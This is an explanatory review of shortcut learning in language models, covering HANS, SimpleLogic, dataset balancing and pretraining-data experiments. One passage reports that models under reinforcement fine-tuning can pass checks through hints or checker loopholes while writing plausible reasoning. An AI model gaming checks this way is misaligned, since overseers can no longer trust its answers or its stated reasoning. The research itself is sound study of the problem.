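# Preventing Shortcut Behaviour in Pretrained Language Models: Training Data, Learning Objectives and Fine-Tuning

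## What a shortcut is, and the three ways proposed to prevent one

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines its rules by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match a large set of examples. Several different rules can match the same examples. Whoever assembled the examples usually had one of them in mind, the intended rule, which stays correct when surface features of the input change. A shortcut is a different rule that also gives right answers on the training examples, and on new examples from the same source, but fails where it and the intended rule disagree.

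Researchers have proposed three ways to keep a language model from learning shortcuts: change the text it learns from, change what training requires it to predict, or train it further on something more targeted. Sceptics argue that each only replaces one shortcut with another.

### Clever Hans and the definition

The problem is older than computing. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated the act in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. People tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it, and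 Hans stopped tapping at that cue. In an ordinary exhibition the questioner was visible and knew the answer, so Hans would have tapped the same number whether he was doing arithmetic or reading faces, and more exhibitions of that kind could not have shown which he was doing.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, equates shortcuts with "Clever Hans behaviour", a term machine learning researchers took from the horse's name, and defines them formally. A task maps a set of input features to a target. A feature is relevant if the intended way of solving the task uses it. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. In the survey's running example, a model should sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the bird's appearance, but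 uses the background instead.

Whether the background is relevant depends on the task, not on the photographs. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Spurious correlations also have different sources. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample of the world would contain that correlation. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the correlation would be an accident of collection, and more careful collecting would remove it.

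### A worked example from language

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", because the actor paid the doctor. But every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly predict that the premise implies the hypothesis.

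McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from pairs like this one. They had good reason to expect models to follow the overlap rule. Models of the time learned the task from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written largely by crowd workers. Where the overlap rule applies, it gives the right answer for 2,158 of those pairs and the wrong answer for 261. A model that followed the rule wherever it could would get fewer than one training example in a thousand wrong because of it. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation.

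The results were consistent with the suspicion. BERT, a leading model in 2019, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored 95% on pairs where relying on word overlap gives the right answer and 16% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on either group. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Three linguists who knew nothing about the project averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

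BERT probably had the grammatical ability it needed, since earlier work had found the same model good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had done too little to train the model to use that ability, and they attributed the failure more to the training set than to the model's design.

### Why a high score settles nothing

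Researchers commonly train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. This is called in-distribution testing because the same process produced the training and test examples. Any correlation that made a shortcut work in training is therefore present in the test too. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples from a different process, and it distinguishes the shortcut from the intended rule only if the difference breaks that correlation.

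A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows this in a simple case. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of similar pictures could have shown which rule the network had learned.

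The same holds for real language data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out examples, but between 0% and 66% on the HANS examples that swap subject and object. MNLI scores would therefore have been almost no help in choosing between the copies. With this much variation, a remedy tested on a single training run may also appear to work by chance.

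### How language models are trained

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a broad body of text from the tokens before it, which is called next-token prediction. BERT, an older design, learned to fill in masked words instead. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, targeted dataset, as in the MNLI experiments. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning has it produce its own answers and rewards the ones that pass a check. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

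Shortcuts can enter at any of these stages. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) traces the overlap rule to crowd workers, who often made up an implied sentence by deleting words from the premise. Pretraining text is also skewed. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 scored 50% or more for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% for all the others, which would be unlikely if it had learned a general rule for shifting letters.

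In reinforcement fine-tuning, the weak point may be the check that scores the model's answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning by an intervention much like Pfungst's. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes when the prompt contains a hint or the check has a loophole, but fails once the experimenter removes that hint or loophole. Such answers can come with a plausible chain of thought, so written reasoning is poor evidence that the model followed the intended rule.

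Larger models still take shortcuts. Du and colleagues reported that, among models with under a billion parameters, bigger versions generalised better. Song and colleagues found the opposite in much larger models, which were often more prone to pick up shortcuts, including ones in the prompt. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that language models frequently skip the intermediate steps and reach the answer through a memorised association or a surface pattern.

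### The remedies and the sceptics

The argument for changing the data is that a model is unlikely to learn a rule its training set does not support. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen argued this in the HANS study and added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the fine-tuning data, MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to roughly 100%. Doing the same to pretraining text takes far more data engineering, which means choosing, filtering, rewriting, reordering or generating the text a model learns from.

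Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, make the case for changing the objective. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier part of an answer while it predicts the next token. They argue that this lets the model use those earlier tokens to fit later ones, a "Clever Hans cheat" that even infinite data would not remove. A developer can replace next-token prediction or add an auxiliary objective, which is an extra term in the training loss that rewards some wanted behaviour.

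Other papers propose preventing shortcuts through fine-tuning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for questions about what characters in a story believe, provided the training data are clean. Data containing shortcuts did harm under both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes detecting, during training, the examples that teach shortcuts and reducing their influence. The three approaches overlap in practice because every fine-tuning run needs both data and an objective.

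The sceptics' most general argument concerns data. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset and too much destroys what the model should learn. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes such statistical cues as inherent to logical reasoning tasks. Both positions leave room for useful remedies, and Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation.

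The HANS study gives more direct evidence of swapping. McCoy and colleagues repeated their data remedy but withheld some sentence types. In one run, the added pairs included passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow, but none whose hypothesis does. BERT's score on the withheld kind of passive ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors") fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) describes a similar pattern in image models, where suppressing one shortcut can strengthen reliance on others. It also offers a method meant to reduce several at once.

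### Four tests for a remedy

Since ordinary accuracy cannot show which of these views is right, a remedy has to pass other tests. The most basic is accuracy on cases where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, which should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in a dataset and then trains against them, still uses HANS for this test. Ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails. With the remedy, it scored 83.7% and 54.3%. The gain on the HANS pairs is large, but the new score is close to the 50% expected from guessing and varied widely between training runs. A model that rejected every implication would score 100% on those pairs, so the test also has to include pairs where overlap gives the right answer. Over HANS as a whole, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%.

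A remedy should also work on shortcuts, or forms of a shortcut, that it did not target. On this test, the HANS experiments support the sceptics less than the results for passive sentences suggest. When McCoy and colleagues left subject-object exchanges out of training, BERT's accuracy on them still rose from 0% to 100%. They also tested a separate dataset of comparative sentences ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), a construction absent from HANS. On the pairs where word overlap misleads, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

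Another test is whether a model retains its other abilities. BERT kept its MNLI accuracy after training with the added pairs (84.4%, against 84.1% before), but an older model that ignores word order dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%. The older model could not represent the intended rule, which may be why training it away from the shortcut reduced its accuracy elsewhere.

It is hardest to show that the model's internal mechanism changed, because good answers on a new test could come from the intended rule or from a different shortcut that happens to fit the test. But differences in mechanism do leave traces inside a model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses the 100 BERT copies and cites a finding that those relying on word overlap and those using syntax fall into separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning regions of low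 training error with worse parameter settings between them. The HANS study examined only answers, so its near-perfect scores could come from a BERT that works out who did what to whom or from one that learned more sentence patterns.

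## Theoretical arguments on whether data can be made free of shortcuts

Changing the training data can prevent shortcuts only if someone can find and remove the spurious correlations in it. Several papers argue that this is harder than it sounds, and some argue that removing them all would be a mistake. Part of the difficulty is that counterexamples to a shortcut can have little effect on what a neural network learns.

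### Why training favours the easier rule

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the parameters so that the right answer to each training example becomes more probable. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss, an example's effect on the model's output is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Examples that the model already answers confidently and correctly therefore change it very little.

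Suppose the intended rule is right on all of 100 yes-or-no examples and the shortcut is right on 95. At the start, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, so each example pushes with a strength of 0.5. The pushes towards the intended rule total 50, and those towards the shortcut total 45, because 95 examples push towards it and five push away from it. The total push towards the intended rule is slightly larger, but if the shortcut is much easier for the network to compute, a similar push will strengthen it much faster.

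A model that uses only the shortcut has the lowest loss when it gives the shortcut's answer 95% probability. The 95 examples then push with a strength of 0.05 each and the other five with 0.95 each, so the total push towards the intended rule has dropped from 50 to 9.5. Half of what remains comes from the 95 examples, and more confident predictions from either rule could reduce that half. Only the five exceptions separate the two rules, and a large network can also fit those by memorising them or by using a second crude rule, like the one about negation in MNLI.

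*Gradient Starvation* (2020) named this effect. In its simplest demonstration, a network that could separate two classes using one feature ignored a second useful one, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser changed that. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme case, in which a network could have used one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones. Its performance stayed perfect when all 249 complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. The mechanism is less certain than the behaviour, because the formal result in *Gradient Starvation* concerns how strongly a trained network responds to one feature as another gets stronger. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that this result does not show the gradients shrinking during training.

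*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that models still rely on a shortcut when the intended rule is always right and the shortcut is only mostly right. It attributes this to training's tendency towards large margins, meaning large distances between the examples and the decision boundary. These results explain how a model can come to rely on a shortcut, but they come from toy datasets and perception tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in language models.

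### A task BERT could solve but did not learn

Honghua Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They built a class of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic, each with facts, rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and tall, and the rules that anyone kind and tall is brave and that anyone brave is famous. The query "Alice is famous" is then true, and proving it takes two steps. A query that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and requires zero to six steps of reasoning, and each rule has one to three conditions. The adjectives carry no meaning and the sentences follow a fixed template, so a model needs no world knowledge and little skill with language.

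The researchers proved that, for a BERT with n layers, some setting of the parameters solves every SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n−2 steps. The proof constructs such a setting. The first layer parses the text, and later layers carry out forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are already met, adding the conclusions to the known facts, and repeating. Each of these layers performs one round, and the last also checks whether the query is among the proved facts. The researchers then built the model with the standard 12 layers, and it solved puzzles of up to ten steps with 100% accuracy. The theorem does not show that training would find suitable parameters.

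To find out, they generated puzzles in two ways. In rule-first sampling (Rule-Priority in the paper), they picked facts, rules and a query at random and then worked out the answer. In label-first sampling (Label-Priority), they first chose which adjectives would be true, then picked random facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, though with different probabilities. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at every depth. The researchers also trained BERT on a mixture of the two and tested it on a slightly altered label-first set, in which a true query tends to have more alternative proofs.

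| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 53.0% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-first | 92.5% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer however the puzzle was sampled, so a model that had learned it would not show these drops. The obvious fix is to train on a mix of the two sources, but a model trained this way did well on both and then failed on the altered set.

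Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned statistical features of the puzzles instead of reasoning. That is probably too simple an account of the model trained on rule-first puzzles, which still got 99.3% of the two-step label-first puzzles right. Crude statistics alone would be unlikely to produce that score. The model may have learned something close to the intended rule for short proofs and relied on statistics for long ones.

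### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

The simplest such statistic is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a puzzle can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true queries. Among rule-first puzzles, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The average length of the rules also helps predict the answer, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. These correlations come from logic rather than careless data collection, so Zhang and colleagues expect them in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them.

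A model may not use a feature just because it predicts the answer, so the researchers tested whether BERT used the number of rules. They discarded puzzles until "true" and "false" were about equally common at each rule count. BERT trained on the ordinary rule-first puzzles scored 88.3% on the balanced ones at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the rule count. Training on balanced puzzles instead raised BERT's score on label-first puzzles at that depth from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing this one feature helped, but most of the gap between rule-first and label-first accuracy remained.

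To balance even that one feature while keeping the dataset's size and spread of rule counts the same, the researchers had to generate ten times as many puzzles as they kept, and they still balanced only puzzles with up to 80 rules (about 90% of the total). Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many.

The amount of data needed grows quickly when several features are balanced together. If the more common answer makes up a share q of the puzzles with some combination of features, the rarer answer makes up 1−q and has to rise to a half. This requires generating at least 0.5/(1−q) times as many puzzles. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so balancing them would take about 5.5 times the data. Among those whose average rule length also fell in a certain narrow range, 97.5% were true, which would take 20 times the data. Adding the condition that the puzzle has 58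 rules raised the share to 99.1% and the data needed to 55.6 times. Each figure covers only one combination of values, so balancing every combination would take even more. Nobody could list all the features to balance either, so the researchers call removing them jointly infeasible.

### Cheaper balancing and written-out proofs

The calculation assumes that puzzles are generated at random and most are thrown away. Editing puzzles is much more efficient. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) made a near-copy of each puzzle with the opposite answer, for instance by replacing a rule that the proof needed with a similar one that did not help. This only doubled the data. In the rule-first puzzles, the correlation between the answer and the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation between the answer and the number of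 rules that conclude with the query fell less, from 0.486 to 0.131. Vompa and Tammet also warn that a model might learn to tell edited puzzles from originals and then use the old statistics on the originals.

Balancing was not enough for their model, a small transformer of the same general design as BERT, which they trained from scratch on rule-first puzzles to answer directly. Without the edited copies, it scored 87.9% on rule-first puzzles and 56.8% on label-first ones. With them, it scored 55.7% and 58.2%. Balancing had removed the shortcut, but the model had learned almost nothing in its place. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model which was reducing its loss only through spurious correlations has no usable signal left once those correlations are removed.

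This changed when the same kind of model learned to write out the proof before answering. It then scored 81.1% on label-first puzzles without the edited copies and 94.5% with them. Practice in writing proofs also helped the model answer directly. Its direct answers reached 85.7% when it had that practice, the edited copies and a change that let it read the whole puzzle at once. But direct answers remained poor on puzzles that needed longer proofs than any in training (62.7%, against 87.1% with written reasoning). The edited copies still helped when the researchers held the number of training examples constant, so the gain from them did not come from extra data.

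Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and found the same failure to transfer. They then trained BART, a model of similar size that can generate text, to write whole proofs. After training on rule-first puzzles, it scored 75.2% on label-first ones, below BERT's 84.7% averaged over all depths. Balancing the number of rules raised BART's score to 83.2%. In both studies, balanced data helped models that wrote out proofs, but writing proofs did not remove the influence of the training distribution.

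Enström and colleagues got a much better result by having BART produce only one proof step at a time. A conventional program checked the step, updated the list of known facts and returned the puzzle to BART. Accuracy was above 99.8% on every test set, whichever set the model had trained on. This makes sense because the number of rules in a puzzle does not reveal which rule to apply next. However, the program did part of the work, so the result applies to the combined system. Some of the few remaining errors came from pretraining, such as writing "courageous" where the rule had "fearless".

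The original result therefore does not carry over to models that reason in writing. Vompa and Tammet also tested Qwen 3, an open 30-billion-parameter model from 2025, on the puzzles without training it on them. It scored above 90% on both kinds of puzzle when it could write out its reasoning. When it and similar open models had to answer directly, accuracy on label-first puzzles fell to about chance from depth 2 onwards. The BERT finding still fairly describes direct answers, at least for models of that size.

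### The dispute over balanced datasets

The intended rule is clear in SimpleLogic, but in ordinary language people disagree about which correlations are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious. The word "amazing" occurs mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own makes any answer more likely than another. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to sort reviews, but their concern is with building and testing machines that understand language.

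They also show why collecting more data does not produce such a dataset. Suppose that people writing examples start from a balanced source but reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. For every positive example with the word, an average of 1−r negative ones remain, so the share of positive examples among those with the word is 1/(2−r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. This share does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger dataset has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect. With r at 0.1, the bias would typically reach two standard errors after about 1,400 examples containing the word.

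Gardner and colleagues applied a stricter test to SNLI, a large inference dataset similar to MNLI, and found a detectable bias in very many words, including ones as ordinary as "for" and "to". Models seem to learn these biases. Given only a single word as input, a model trained on SNLI assigned the answer associated with that word 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the most biased words than for the least biased. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may be different.

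Their analysis supports editing if the edits change different features independently and about half of them change the answer, because the edited dataset is then free of single-word bias. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions came close to that proportion (a median of 43% per word), and most of the bias disappeared. Edits to film reviews changed the answer every time, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. This analysis treats the edited examples as a separate dataset, whereas Vompa and Tammet trained on originals and edited copies together. The biases in the two halves were opposite, so they nearly cancelled out.

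Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words is not enough. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would fix this, but the same problem would then arise with triples. If the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not know whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

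The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Balancing every combination also balances the ones that determine the right answer, which a dataset builder who knows the intended rule has no reason to do. The paper's historical evidence is also ambiguous. It describes how researchers repeatedly filtered datasets to remove easy examples, but larger models soon did well on the filtered datasets too. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93%. The paper attributes this to models finding subtler correlations, but the models may also have got better at the task.

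Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and someone who asks who the president is usually means the current one. Readers rely on such defaults when the text does not settle the matter, and a model trained on fully balanced data would lack them. Schwartz and Stanovsky would instead add more contexts that override the defaults, such as negation and sarcasm, including in pretraining text. They would also let models decline to answer. One sentiment model they tried classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could equally have been unpleasant.

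Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions Gardner and colleagues' definition. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious in the causal sense, but a statistical test does not distinguish it from the other. It is also the one likely to fail in another setting, where people may prefer sushi.

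The test can also miss a word that matters. If exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones contained a negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" would predict the sentiment on its own, although changing either would reverse it. This balance requires several coincidences even in Eisenstein's three-part sentences, and he expects it to be extremely rare in real language. He concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the harmful correlations. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the answer often depends on a feature that is not enough to determine it, and that making a model ignore such a feature would be wrong.

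The number of rules in SimpleLogic is a mixed case too. Adding a rule can change the answer, but only if the rule completes a proof. A model needs pairs of puzzles with the same number of rules but different answers, and someone who understands the logic can write a program to produce them. For most language tasks, nobody can write such a program because nobody has fully described the rule the model is meant to learn.

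### The argument that pretraining is the trap

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, blame shortcuts on the pretraining objective. Most text on the internet records the results of reasoning without the steps. A model trained to predict the next token of such text can lower its loss using correlations between nearby tokens. For example, it can learn from a list of sums that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Han and colleagues hypothesise that this leaves models in a local minimum, a state that no small change improves although a better one exists, and that later reinforcement learning cannot easily move them out of it.

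Han and colleagues draw their main analogy from the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and then from reward, while AlphaZero learned from reward alone and became stronger. Because the two systems also differed in other ways, they ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. The agent trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated expert players. Against agents that had imitated experts and then trained by reward, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on the strength of a penalty for moving away from the imitated play. Developers commonly use such a penalty with language models, because without it a model may earn reward by producing gibberish.

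The larger margin came with the stricter penalty, so the penalty accounts for at least part of the result. The paper acknowledges that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could eventually play equally well. Pretraining therefore makes the trap hard to escape in practice, but not impossible.

Their test on a language model does not isolate the effect of pretraining either. They took Qwen 1.5B, which had already gone through next-token pretraining, and gave it multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. It started at 89% on the test questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%, while supervised fine-tuning on bare answers followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%, despite a score of 100% on the training questions. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer without working through the problem, and reinforcement learning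 did not reverse this. The result is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers, but the best-performing model had also gone through the next-token pretraining that is supposed to trap models in shortcuts.

The same is true of their tests with obscure programming languages. In a language with only eight commands, o1, a 2024 model with extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, copied a short string correctly 95% of the time, while none of the other five models exceeded 9%. But o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning apparently helped a great deal, though not with every task. Direct tests of whether reinforcement learning can overcome the limits of pretraining have since had mixed results. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) treats the usual order, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning,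 as an advantage.

Han and colleagues propose three changes:

- Train models to reason by reward from the beginning, so that they have to find the intermediate steps themselves.
- Begin with synthetic tasks that use few tokens, because a model choosing at random among some 40,000 tokens would almost never earn a reward. Developers would then add harder tasks and larger vocabularies, and finally transfer the middle layers of the network to natural language.
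- Store knowledge in an external memory and let the reasoning part see only a short stretch of text at a time, which gives it fewer chance correlations to exploit.

They did not build such a system, and they acknowledge that reward-based training takes a lot of compute and that knowledge and reasoning may not be cleanly separable. They also note that narrow or badly designed synthetic tasks could limit a model much as internet text does. A model could also learn shortcuts from those tasks, as BERT did from SimpleLogic.

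Later proposals add rewards to pretraining on ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason before each prediction and rewards it when the predicted token is correct. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with the next segment of text, and *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning that improves prediction, without a separate program to check answers. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes a smaller change. It keeps next-token prediction but reshapes the loss to give later reinforcement learning a better starting point. These methods don't need synthetic tasks, but a correct token earns the same reward whether the model reached it by the intended rule or by a spurious correlation.

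## Pretraining experiments that change the data

Han and colleagues blame the pretraining objective, but the way the training text presents information could also push a model towards a shortcut. Several research groups have kept next-token prediction and changed only the text, then checked whether fine-tuning could make up for what the text lacked. Most generated the text with programs, because nobody knows everything in a training set taken from the web.

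### Facts a model could recite but not retrieve

A model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned the fact from a biography, or it may have seen the same question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this ambiguity by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program chose these facts at random, so a person's birth date gave no clue to their university. Only the place of work depended on another fact, the employer. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates.

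In the basic version, each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style model (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies for 540 passes. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The pretraining biographies contained the answers to all of these questions.

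The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly. When all of its parameters were fine-tuned, it also answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, but it answered almost none correctly about the others. LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small number of added ones, reached only 9.7% accuracy on those other people. Over half of these correct answers were birth dates (33% correct), which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the data.

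Changing the biographies made a large difference, even though the model and the training settings stayed the same:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |

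To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li placed probes at several points in each biography. Probes are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal activations. When each person had one biography in the standard order, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right.

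The model had apparently learned to predict each fact from the facts before it, for example that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. This shortcut completes every training biography correctly but is useless when a question gives only the person's name.

When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them. The facts that came earlier now varied between biographies, so the name was the only cue that was always available. Another probe received only a person's name, and its accuracy closely followed question-answering accuracy across the datasets. These results are better evidence of a changed mechanism than the HANS study provides, although a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

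Training a model to fill in masked words, as with BERT, did not solve the problem. The model did well on birth dates and subjects of study but poorly on the other facts, even when the training data included reworded biographies. It had an easier way to fill the gaps than using the person's name. For instance, the state abbreviation "WA" helps to predict "Bellevue".

### Studying to pass the test

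Rewording the biographies was unnecessary when the questions were included from the start of training. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, a model learned from scratch on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people. Even with only one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. On more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy was 77.7%.

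They liken this to "studying to pass the test" because the model first learned the answers to the training questions, which helped it memorise the biographies of the same people. It memorised the other biographies only later, when it also began to answer questions about the people in them. This is similar to a student starting with past exam papers and then searching the textbook for the answers.

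The model had never seen a question about the people in the test, so the comparison describes an odd way of learning more than a fault in the result. However, four-fifths of the training entries were questions, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and a higher share of questions improved the results. The test questions also took the same six forms as the training questions, so the score doesn't show whether the model could answer questions that asked for a fact in reverse or required combining two facts.

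A developer may not need to reword every fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining text, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with general text improved the model's English but did not produce this gain, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the text containing the facts the model should retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model to reword rare but important documents before pretraining.

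### Learning from corrected mistakes

In another study in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model to correct itself. They generated school-style word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A written solution calculates the quantities one at a time. The arithmetic is easy, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on.

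The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into the solutions used for pretraining. Each mistake named a quantity that the solver could not yet calculate, and was followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Models trained with mistakes did better than models trained without them, even though they saw fewer problems because the total number of tokens was the same. For models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78% without mistakes to 94% when each step had a 50% chance of an inserted mistake.

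Even when the training data had a 20% chance of a mistake at each step, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per test problem on average, so they had not simply learned to make mistakes. Excluding the mistakes from the training loss made little difference to accuracy.

Fine-tuning on corrections was much less successful than pretraining on them. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and used LoRA to train it on solutions that contained mistakes and their corrections. Its average accuracy was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% afterward, depending on the settings. A model trained on corrections throughout pretraining scored 96.2%.

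Fine-tuning all the parameters did work, with an average accuracy of 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Training on corrections from the start, for the same total number of tokens, gave about the same accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that light fine-tuning is limited and that leaving corrections until later takes extra training, but not that a pretrained model is unable to learn them.

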